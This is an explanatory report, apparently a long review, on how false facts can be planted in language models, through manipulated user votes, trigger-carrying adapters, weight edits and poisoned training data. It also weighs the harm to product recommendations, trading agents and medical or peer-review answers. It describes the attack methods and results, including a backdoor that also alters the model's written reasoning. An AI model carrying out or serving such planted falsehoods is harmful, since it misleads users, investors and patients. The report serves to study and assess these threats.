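Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers use these votes for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use such votes to plant a false fact. Users can vote only on what the model has already written, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it appears.

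The random choice matters for the training because a vote can reinforce the false statement only if the model sometimes writes it. If the model always wrote it, a vote would have little left to reinforce. When both statements are about equally likely, a vote for one clearly favours it over the other. The attacker then relies on this preference spreading from the artificial request to ordinary questions on the same subject.

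Hilel and colleagues tested this with an invented jungle animal called a wag. They trained Zephyr, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attack. Before training, the model preferred the invented description to an ordinary answer (such as that Wag is a dog-walking app) on 5 per cent of the test questions. After training, it did so on 51 per cent. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the attacker also included a plain question about wags in each request, and to 97 per cent when the researchers wrote the poisoned answers themselves, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

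The test gave the model two statements and checked which one it assigned the higher probability. A model with no preference would choose the false one about half the time, so the rise from 5 to 51 per cent means that the votes roughly cancelled the model's preference for the ordinary answer. It doesn't mean that half of users who asked an open question would be told about the jungle animal. General performance on a short version of the MMLU examination stayed at around 60 per cent.

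The planted fact had no trigger, so once the developer had trained on the votes, the changed model would serve everyone, including people who had never seen the attacker's request. The experiment simulated this process rather than attacking a public chatbot, and it covered one model and one method of learning from votes. Developers of commercial chatbots may already filter suspicious ratings, and they may have so many ratings that 200 would be a tiny fraction. In a test with fake financial news, however, adding thousands of ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. Hilel and colleagues did not examine whether the false claims would survive another round of training.

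Souly and colleagues report that Rando and Tramèr also used human feedback to install triggers, by poisoning the data from which a model learns people's preferences. That attack needs more access than a vote button provides, because the attacker has to control part of the training data.

### Adapters that carry a trigger

An adapter can carry a backdoor into a model that its developer has trained with perfectly clean data. When someone loads an adapter, each affected layer of the model computes

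Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix and BA is the adapter's contribution. A poisoned adapter has learned a contribution that does the advertised job on ordinary inputs and also pushes the output towards the attacker's claim when x contains signs of the trigger. The backdoor is stored entirely in A and B. Removing the adapter removes it, but everyone who loads the same file gets the same behaviour.

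Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, built such adapters for LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and for a Chinese model, ChatGLM2. The triggers were ordinary phrases, such as a request for more information. When triggered, the LLaMA adapter added a link to a fake website to the answer, and a medical adapter for ChatGLM2 recommended a drug the attacker had chosen. Training required a single gaming graphics card.

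They tried two improvements on simply adding the trigger and target to the training data. In the first, a stronger language model rewrote the poisoned examples so that the attacker's content fitted in naturally. The second starts from a popular adapter that someone else has already published. The attacker trains a separate adapter very heavily on the trigger and adds the two together, so that a layer computes

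Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

The first adapter (B₁A₁) keeps its useful skill, and the second (B₂A₂) should have little effect unless the trigger is present. In a 13-billion-parameter model with 492 poisoned examples, this method raised the share of triggered answers containing the attacker's keywords from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent. As with AutoBackdoor, the score was based on a keyword search.

The backdoor also worked when Dong and colleagues loaded the heavily trained adapter into Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that others had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the activations in Alpaca and Vicuna probably still resemble the ones the adapter was trained to respond to. An attacker can therefore affect models that didn't exist when the adapter was made. However, the researchers loaded the adapter after these models had been fine-tuned, so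 the result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive later training.

Later work made it easier to attack an adapter without its training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with a published adapter and a description of what it is for. They use a language model to generate suitable questions and collect the adapter's answers to them. They then train a heavily poisoned copy and merge it with the original, keeping the parts of the original that matter most for its normal work.

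They tested this on six public adapters, including a chatbot, a medical question-answering model and one that writes satirical news in Russian. On the first four, the merged adapters activated by mistake 50 to 70 per cent less often than those made by earlier methods. The attacker can also make the backdoor stronger or better hidden by changing the balance of the merge, without retraining. The planted behaviours varied with the adapter's task, so the overall results don't measure how well the method plants false facts in particular.

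Chen and colleagues count over 3,000 adapters for Llama models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and point out that no authority checks or certifies them. The big base models usually come from well-known organisations, but individuals make most of the adapters. If someone added a backdoor to a copy of a useful adapter, the copy would look much like any other version.

*Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes an adapter whose trigger changes both the answer and the written reasoning that comes before it. Some people read a model's reasoning to check its conclusions, so reasoning that leads to the false answer gives them another reason to accept that answer.

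### Editing the weights

Someone with a copy of a model can also change a fact without any training examples. Editing methods treat certain weight matrices as a kind of lookup table, in which an input vector k that stands for a subject produces an output vector that helps the model recall something about it. To replace that output with a new one, v*, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

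The new matrix maps the input k to exactly v*. For an input at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. The inputs for real subjects overlap somewhat, so practical methods include corrections to protect other facts.

The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in July 2023. The company edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the moon. The edited model otherwise behaved normally, and its score on a public benchmark barely changed. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original, to show how easily someone could download the wrong model.

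PoisonGPT had no separate trigger, since anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* showed that direct editing can also create a triggered backdoor, but the one-word verdicts in that experiment are simpler than a false statement that has to fit into many different answers. When Slocum and colleagues planted facts by editing, the models seldom used them in their reasoning.

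Weight editing may also be less effective on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested several published attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. PoisonGPT's success on a 2021 model is therefore a poor guide to how well the same edit would work today. This is only a small obstacle for an attacker who has the weights, because they can fine-tune the model instead.

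## What could it do to information about companies, products and markets?

A false claim about a company can lead people to buy the wrong product or trade its shares on bad information. The evidence on products includes real backdoors, while the evidence on markets comes mostly from false text that reached models or traders from outside. The market evidence shows how much harm a false claim can do once someone acts on it, but not whether a backdoor could deliver that claim.

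### Slanted recommendations

In AutoBackdoor, Li and colleagues trained models to recommend McDonald's whenever a question contained the phrase "fast food". With 100 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate was 89 per cent for Llama, 93 for Mistral and 82 for Qwen. Unpoisoned models named McDonald's at most 36 per cent of the time, so the backdoor added at least 46 percentage points to the rate. With 10 poisoned pairs, Qwen's rate was 31 per cent, no higher than an unpoisoned model might score.

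McDonald's sells fast food, so these answers need not contain anything false. Similarly, "Dunmarrow's flour is a good choice for bread" is an opinion, even if an attacker planted it, while "Dunmarrow's wheat flour contains no gluten" is a false factual claim that could make someone ill. Anyone can disprove the gluten claim by reading the label, but the slant in the recommendation becomes visible only when someone compares many answers with those of a clean model. A backdoor could combine the two by recommending the flour because it supposedly contains no gluten, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

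Online shops and streaming services also use language models to choose what to show each customer. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes a backdoor for such systems called BadRec. The model receives a list of a user's past choices and a pool of candidates, and picks the next item from the pool. The attacker adds a trigger to the titles of a few items and creates fake users who choose them. After training on this data, the model is meant to pick any item with the trigger in its title, regardless of what the customer likes.

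Ning and colleagues tested a system called LLaRA on three public datasets, with 1 per cent of the training examples poisoned. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of trigger (characters, a word or a sentence), each placed at the end of the title or at a random point in it.

| Dataset | Correct picks, clean model | Correct picks, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music (LastFM) | 48% | 47–52% | 98–100% |
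| Films (MovieLens) | 41% | 43–47% | 96–100% |
| Games (Steam) | 41% | 43–47% | 99–100% |

The backdoored models did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary items, and usually slightly better. The percentages for music and films are consistent with test sets of only about 120 and 95 cases, so differences of a few points in those two categories mean little. The small samples hardly matter for the attack success rates, because those are so high.

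Merchants activate this backdoor by adding extra characters to a product's name. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee of an online shop who installs the backdoor and then sells this trigger to merchants. Customers type nothing unusual and may never notice the extra characters. But the model's output only ranks items and contains no claims about them, so BadRec slants recommendations rather than injecting hallucinations.

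### False financial news from user votes

The experiment that used thumbs-up votes to plant facts about an invented animal also covered financial news. Hilel and colleagues planted four false headlines: Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9 per cent in a day, the US central bank had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points in an emergency meeting, and US unemployment had jumped to 10.4 per cent. For each mix of poisoned and ordinary ratings, they trained 240 models, 60 per headline.

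With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the models' preference for the false headlines from 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it rose from 32 to 73 per cent, so five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the effect by less than a third. Hilel and colleagues summarise their results as 75 to 87 per cent success with 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, although 73 per cent is just below that range.

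As with the invented animal, these figures measure which of two statements the model preferred, not how often it would report the false news when asked an open question. Even before any poisoning, the model preferred the false headline about a third of the time. These headlines had no trigger either.

News is awkward to plant in a model's weights because it goes out of date. The attacker has to choose the headline before the developer trains on the votes, and the new model may reach users weeks or months later. By then, anyone can look up what the index did on the day in question. A claim that stays current would suit the attacker better, such as that Dunmarrow Mills owns a valuable battery patent or once settled a fraud case. Li and colleagues report a "financial fraud" result but don't describe the fraud, so their result doesn't help to judge such claims.

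### What false news does to trading agents

A trading agent is an AI system that reads market data and news and then places orders. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how often false news changes such an agent's decisions. The false text came from outside the model. The study did not alter the model's weights or cover poisoned training data, so it measures the damage a false claim can do but not how well a backdoor would work.

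The researchers' main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, it received recent prices, technical indicators and some news. It then decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers recorded its normal decision, added one false item to the news and ran it again. They counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. In 150 repeat runs without a false item, the decision never changed.

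The whole study covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main comparison, fabricated news changed 62 per cent of decisions, while injected instructions, such as a command to ignore earlier orders, changed 14 per cent. The second figure rises to 16 per cent if it excludes a group of instructions that targeted tools the agent didn't have. Wang and Saxena explain the gap by saying that the agent's job is to act on news, whereas an instruction to abandon its strategy conflicts with that job.

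In a separate set of 990 runs with invented events, such as a takeover or a regulator's decision, the agent changed its decision in 543. In 87 per cent of those 543, it bought on false good news or sold on false bad news. When the false story was about a different company from the one the agent was deciding on, only 7 per cent of decisions changed.

Presenting the same event as unconfirmed reduced the success rate of some of the strongest items by 60 to 80 per cent. Injected hallucinations usually lack such hedges, so an agent that reads one in another model's answer would probably treat it like a confident news report.

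Some false items changed fewer decisions when the model was larger. On the five strongest attacks, the share of changed decisions was 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent with GPT-4o and 45 per cent with GPT-5. The larger models could detect a false item that contradicted the prices they were given, but they could not check whether a reported arrest had happened.

### Several agents instead of one

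Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks, with 200 attacked runs each. The last column compares each arrangement's decisions with those it would normally make, so that a system doesn't score better just by trading less.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed, compared with a single agent's normal decision | Compared with its own normal decision |
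|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, then trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts debating for two rounds, then trader | 74% | 84% |

In the arrangement with the aggregator, one agent combined reports on the company's finances, its price pattern and the mood of the news, and the trader read this cautious summary instead of the raw story. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like a consensus. The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, even when the trader ignored it, so the protection came from how the trader received the information.

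That protection might not work against a backdoor. If the analysts, the aggregator and the trader all run on the same backdoored model, and the trigger appears in each of their inputs, the aggregator may produce the same falsehood it is meant to catch. But a planted claim might influence a trading agent less than false news does. Wang and Saxena cite research in which models followed coherent-looking text in their input over what they had learned in training. An agent with a backdoor about Dunmarrow might therefore drop the false claim after reading an accurate company report.

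### What a wrong trade costs

False news can change a trading agent's decisions without always losing it money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving an agent $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. Each false item of good news led it to place about $16,000 of orders, but a single false item made little difference to the final balance. When the false good news continued throughout the period, the accounts ended $1,309 higher than normal on average, mainly because one of the stocks rose sharply. Continuous false bad news left them $309 lower than normal.

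The owners who made extra profit had still taken risks they hadn't chosen. With the false good news, an account's largest fall from its peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. The replay used historical prices, which the agent's orders could not move, so it can't show what would happen if thousands of agents made the same trade.

### The false Associated Press tweet

The usual example of how strongly markets can react to a falsehood is from 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index dropped 143.5 points, according to *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015). Daily Maverick (2013) reports that markets plunged within three minutes of the post and, citing Reuters data, that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5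 billion in value.

Readers could have checked the tweet against AP's own news wire, which media outlets around the world use as a source. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared there. The Dow fell 0.9 per cent and recovered almost as quickly once people knew the truth, but many trades had already taken place.

The tweet came from a trusted account with nearly two million followers, concerned the whole country and reached everyone at once. A backdoor has none of these advantages by itself, and the people or agents who activate it ask their questions at different times. The 2013 crash shows how sensitive prices are to a falsehood that spreads instantly, but it is a poor estimate of what a backdoor could do.

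### What a triggered claim would need to move a price

A backdoor could move a share price only if it reached enough people or agents, they acted without checking, and their orders arrived at about the same time. By late September 2026, more than 150,000 customers of the US brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

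Suppose all those agents ran on one backdoored model that names Dunmarrow as a leading battery supplier. This overestimates the backdoor's reach, since customers can choose between models from different companies. If one agent in 1,000 looks into battery suppliers on a given day, 150 agents encounter the trigger. If the backdoor works 90 per cent of the time and two-thirds of the affected agents buy without checking, 90 agents place orders. At $2,000 each, the orders total $180,000.

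If $1 billion of a company's shares change hands each day, the 90 orders would make up less than 0.02 per cent of that trade, and nobody would notice. If only $900,000 of Dunmarrow's shares change hands each day, the orders would make up 20 per cent. Timing also matters. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so about $2,300 of Dunmarrow's shares would normally change hands per minute. If all 90 orders arrived in the same minute, they would total nearly 80 times that amount.

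Agents could act together without anyone coordinating them. Robinhood's customers can tell an agent to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, so many agents may look at the same subject within a few minutes. A real news story about batteries could also lead many agents to look at the same subject at once. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, a Swedish article on small investors who let AI manage their shares, warns that agents built on the same public data and similar models may make the same decision at once. It compares this with the "quant crash" of 2007, when supposedly independent trading strategies moved together.

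An attacker faces a trade-off in choosing a company. Realtid also mentions research in which AI models asked to build investment strategies tended to pick highly valued companies with a lot of media coverage. Many agents would ask about such a company, but its trading volume is so large that their orders would hardly move the share price. A few orders could move a small company's share price, as with Dunmarrow, but few agents would ask about it.

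Other traders would also limit the effect. If the price rose well above what Dunmarrow was worth, people who knew it only made flour could sell shares to the misled agents, which would push the price back down. Wang and Saxena argue that for a crash on the scale of 2013, the false claim would have to reach many traders at once, in a thinly traded market, with no time for people to intervene. An attacker who wanted a quick price move would probably choose a public post over a backdoor.

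A backdoor seems better suited to influencing decisions that don't depend on timing. A purchasing manager who asks for battery suppliers in March and a bank employee who asks in June could both receive the claim about Dunmarrow, and they wouldn't need to act at the same time for it to do harm. None of the trading experiments measures this slower harm.

### Who checks before trading?

Professional traders might limit the harm by comparing any surprising claim with company filings, prices and other news services. They could disprove a false claim about what a listed company makes within minutes by reading its annual report. The quick recovery in 2013 also suggests that enough professionals check claims to correct a large error soon after it appears.

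But checking takes time, and some traders pay for speed. Carrier Management (2013) described the false tweet as the biggest test so far for firms that searched social media for trading signals, often for clients who valued speed above all. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' reports. But academic prototypes are a poor guide to what banks use, and banks seldom publish such details.

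More is publicly known about the tools for private investors. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases* quotes a company executive describing the audience at that point as early adopters. In late September the company began offering ready-made agents to all its roughly 29 million customers, who can give instructions in plain English and choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Wang and Saxena did not test any of the three models that Roberts saw offered, so their percentages may not apply to these agents.

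Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, and customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. These measures reduce the possible loss but don't test whether a claim is true. Customers can also require the agent to ask for approval before each trade, which gives them a chance to check the claim. But a customer who wants the agent to trade overnight has an obvious reason to turn this requirement off.

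Private investors also build their own checks. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor whose agent scores possible trades and checks the best one against a list of criteria before buying. The agent looks for large trades by other investors, so it would follow investors who had acted on a false claim. Another investor uses one agent to find promising shares, another to review the portfolio each day and a third to write a weekly report. All three run on Anthropic's model Claude, so a backdoor in Claude could affect both the agent that picks the shares and the one that reviews them.

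A growing number of trades depend on such arrangements. The head of the US business of Moomoo, another brokerage, told the Hindustan Times that agents might execute about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of 2026. It is unclear who would pay if a false claim led to losses. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that following its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. Democratic members of a US House committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for its view on the responsibilities of brokers and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

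## What could it do to scientific and medical information?

A false medical claim can harm patients one at a time, without the coordinated trading needed to move a share price. The evidence includes a drug recommendation and favourable peer reviews that appear only with a trigger, and vaccine misinformation that appears without one. In another well-documented case, chatbots described an invented disease as real.

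### A planted drug recommendation

The closest test of a triggered medical falsehood dates from 2023, when Dong and colleagues trained an adapter for ChatGLM2, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters, on 10,000 medical questions and answers in Chinese. In 100 of these pairs, they added a request for an effective drug to the question and a sentence recommending a placeholder drug to the answer. With the adapter, the chatbot named that drug in over 92.5 per cent of its answers to questions containing the request.

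The planted sentence was always the same, so the adapter recommended one drug for every illness. A doctor would soon notice that it gave the same advice for asthma and a broken wrist. Dong and colleagues mention tying a drug to a particular disease, which would be harder to spot, but they didn't test it.

It was also hard to make the recommendation blend in. When a stronger model rewrote the poisoned examples so that the drug fitted each answer, the success rate fell below 20 per cent with the same number of examples. At least 90 per cent of the rewritten sentences differed from one another, so the adapter had no fixed wording to memorise. The 92.5 per cent figure therefore measures how well an adapter learns a stock sentence. A recommendation tailored to each patient would probably need more examples.

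The drug's name appeared in at most 4 of each medical adapter's 512 answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4 and 30 volunteers rated the ordinary answers of backdoored English-language models about as highly as those of clean ones, but they did not rate the medical model. Dong and colleagues measured how many words the medical adapter's answers shared with reference answers, and poisoning barely changed the overlap. Word overlap is a weak test of medical quality, because a dangerous dose can differ from a safe one by a single digit.

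ChatGLM2 is several generations old. Dong and colleagues report that the simplest version of their attack also worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3, though not with medical data. The nearest later figure is AutoBackdoor's 98 per cent for an unspecified piece of medical misinformation. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in 2025, notes that people can still trick heavily safeguarded commercial models into producing harmful output. Newer models are therefore not immune, but these results don't show how often a current medical assistant would recommend an attacker's drug.

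### Vaccine misinformation in the training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 1 million of 100 billion pretraining tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they write that this took 2,000 generated articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5.

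Harmful content in the model's output then rose by 4.8 per cent. A model that gave 20 harmful answers in 100 would now give about 21 if this is a relative increase, or about 25 if it means percentage points. Either increase is small compared with the success rates of triggered attacks. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the harmful answers were responses to adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how often a patient with an ordinary question would be misinformed.

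The misinformation had no trigger, and the training data also contained true information about vaccines that could counteract it. The misinformation came to a million tokens, roughly as many as Zhang and colleagues used for each false comparison.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, calls this unexpected, but most benchmark questions probably had nothing to do with vaccines. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers shouldn't rely on benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

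### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen a model's answers using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as two things joined by a relationship, such as "measles vaccine, prevents, measles". In outline, the screen finds such relationships in an answer and flags those that the graph doesn't support.

Unlike semantic entropy, this screen doesn't depend on whether the model's answers agree with one another, so it should work equally well on triggered claims, as long as it checks the answers users receive. Alber and colleagues tested it only on models without a trigger.

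The screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that were correct), was 85.7 per cent. Precision was therefore about 80 per cent, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

In everyday use, the share of false alarms could be much higher. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 medical answers a day, 100 of them harmful, and the screen wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. The screen would catch 92 of the harmful answers but also flag about 2,000 sound ones. Someone would have to review all the flagged answers, or the assistant would have to withhold much correct advice.

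A graph also can't confirm a fact that it doesn't contain. A genuine new finding may look unsupported, and a false dose may pass if the graph records only which drug treats which disease. An attacker could also target the graph, because researchers often build such graphs from medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether an attacker could use a language model to corrupt these graphs.

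### Favourable peer reviews on cue

In the third main task of the AutoBackdoor experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to praise scientific papers regardless of their quality. They collected 5,000 papers and their public reviews from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and kept 2,247 pairs after removing short reviews and papers without a final summary review. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write normal reviews. They then trained it on a mixture in which some papers contained a trigger, a stock sentence of self-praise in the abstract, and received a "strong accept".

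Here a paper's author activates the backdoor, and the victim is the conference or journal that uses the model. Li and colleagues put the trigger into 100 papers that were not in the model's training data and counted the favourable verdicts. They then tried to repair each model by training it on new, clean paper-review pairs.

| Poisoning rate | Favourable verdicts with the trigger | After clean training |
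|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 56% | 0% |

With 100 papers, the 56 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Li and colleagues don't report how often a clean model would give the same papers a "strong accept". The zeros after repair suggest that it rarely would, so even the 8 per cent is probably due to the backdoor. They are also unclear about what counted as a success, which they define as a "strong accept" in one place and a confident acceptance in another. Their sample review gives a rating of 8, but a strong accept at ICLR is a 10.

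Training in two stages made a large difference. When Li and colleagues skipped the clean stage and trained on the mixture from the start, the success rate stayed below 23 per cent. The reviews were also worse, matching GPT-4o's verdicts on 21 to 52 per cent of clean papers, compared with 65 to 85 per cent after two-stage training. They conclude that a model must be able to review papers before anyone can plant a backdoor in its reviews.

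They explain the successful repair similarly, suggesting that the model drops the backdoor as it relearns a demanding task. But the repair data also suited the problem unusually well, because they were papers with honest reviews, the kind of input the backdoor affected. A journal that trained such a model on its own past reviews might remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. Li and colleagues report the repair only for the one-sentence trigger and don't say how good the reviews were afterwards.

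### Why a long paper may weaken a trigger

The peer-review backdoor worked only about half the time even when half the data were poisoned, whereas the McDonald's claim needed far less poisoned data in Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that the papers' length weakened the trigger.

This could happen through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Each token i gets a score sᵢ for its relevance, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

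aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose a trigger has 10 tokens and each scores 5 points higher than every other token in the input. In a question of 20 tokens, the trigger gets 99 per cent of the attention weight. In a paper of 10,000 tokens, it gets only 13 per cent, because the small weights of thousands of other tokens add up. A model can compensate by learning a higher score for the trigger, but that may take more training.

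Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make an AI agent send phishing emails. Some versions of the attack failed, and they suspect that the long instructions around the user's request made the model less likely to respond to the trigger. In their other experiments, a trigger and target at the start of the text worked better than the same pair at the end.

However, the peer-review results don't fit the length explanation very well. Li and colleagues also tried a trigger of about 100 words, roughly nine times as long as the short one. In the simplified calculation, 100 trigger tokens would get 60 per cent of the weight instead of 13, so the long trigger should have worked much better. But its best success rate was 51 per cent, about the same as the short trigger's 56.

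The low rates may have other causes. Many authors praise their ordinary papers' importance in similar words, and honest reviews of those papers would partly contradict the poisoned ones. Li and colleagues also changed the weights in much smaller steps than in the McDonald's experiment, and they limited training to 1 million tokens, or about 445 for each of the 2,247 pairs, so the model can't have trained on all the papers in full. A better test would keep the training the same and vary only the length of the papers.

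### Why false science is hard to notice

Few people can tell whether a paper reports an enzyme's behaviour correctly, though most know that McDonald's is not an AI company. People usually ask a model about such things because they don't know the answer, and checking it may require a specialist, a journal subscription or a laboratory. An attacker also has a technical reason to prefer subtle false claims, since Slocum and colleagues found that these can be implanted in models more deeply than absurd ones.

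Citations make a false claim look better supported. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists fabricated or misrepresented references as one of seven types of medical hallucination. Li and colleagues name fabricated citations as a possible aim of hallucination injection, but their experiment did not include any. Readers can catch an invented reference by searching for it and finding nothing. But if the attacker has posted a document under that title, the search will succeed, and readers will have to judge the document itself.

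A model's own knowledge doesn't reliably prevent false medical statements. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that unpoisoned models often went along with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. A false statement about a drug is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the model may just be agreeing with its user.

### The invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether language models would filter out false information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team began spreading information about the fake condition in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. The preprints were full of jokes. The lead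 author's name means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

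In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how a chatbot would reach the diagnosis. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after ruling those out and after the user reported long hours at a screen. The disease appeared only in certain conversations, as a triggered claim would, but nobody had trained a model to respond to those circumstances, which were the ones the false documents described.

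Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots could have picked up the claim from web pages collected for training or through live access to the internet. Live access is more likely for the April 2024 answers, because developers usually need months to train and release a model and the false documents were only weeks old. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, did not appear until 6 May. Later models may also have learned the name in training. Asking them about it with web search turned off would help show whether they did.

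Other researchers also lent support to the false claim by citing the preprints, and an article in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real, but doesn't report a before-and-after comparison. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew the May 2024 paper on 10 April 2026, after 23 months online. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the hoax that month. Such a quick correction is easier to explain if the chatbots were retrieving information about the disease from the web than if they had learned it in training.

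Realistic presentation may influence models more than the quality of the evidence does. Lenz quotes a February 2026 news report about a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which models accepted false medical claims that appeared in realistic medical notes or social media discussions. Here, too, the false text was supplied while the model was running. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions in retrieved documents as often a more pressing problem than data poisoning for medical tools that search for information.

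*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. If one in 10,000 of them asked about sore eyes after screen use, 4,000 people a day could encounter a false claim tied to that subject.

Invented findings can also enter the literature without any AI system. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a report of a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen, along with five other papers that shared authors. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that investigators believed the images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition with the same name as the man's. People appear to have copied that falsehood themselves. None of the six papers had been cited when the journal retracted them, but a developer could still have collected their text to train a model.

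## How could one model's false claim spread to other models, people and decisions?

A backdoored model needs its trigger to produce a false claim, but the answer is ordinary text that people can copy into a report and other AI agents can read without the trigger. The trigger has to be passed on only if the backdoor itself spreads to a second model, which can happen when a developer trains that model on the first one's answers.

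### From an answer to a decision

Suppose a buyer asks a backdoored assistant for the leading battery suppliers, and its list falsely includes Dunmarrow Mills. If the buyer then asks it to plan an order, the plan will probably include Dunmarrow, because the trigger and the false answer are still in the conversation. If a colleague asks in a new conversation how much credit to give Dunmarrow, that conversation contains neither the trigger nor the false answer. The false claim can then affect the decision only if the model also uses it without the trigger.

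A falsehood trained in without a trigger has no such limit, but it can affect decisions much less than answers to direct questions suggest. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each country. Control models were trained on matching sentences with the true capitals. In direct comparisons, the models trained on false sentences assigned a higher probability to the planted capital than to the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases.

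The models then answered questions in a game called Guess the Capital. Eight cards show the true capital, the planted one and six other cities. Without seeing the full set of cards, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so the pick can change only if the answers do. These are the results for five of the eight models.

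| Model | Planted capital preferred in direct questions | Planted card picked: control | Planted card picked: false training | Right card picked: control | Right card picked: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
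| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |

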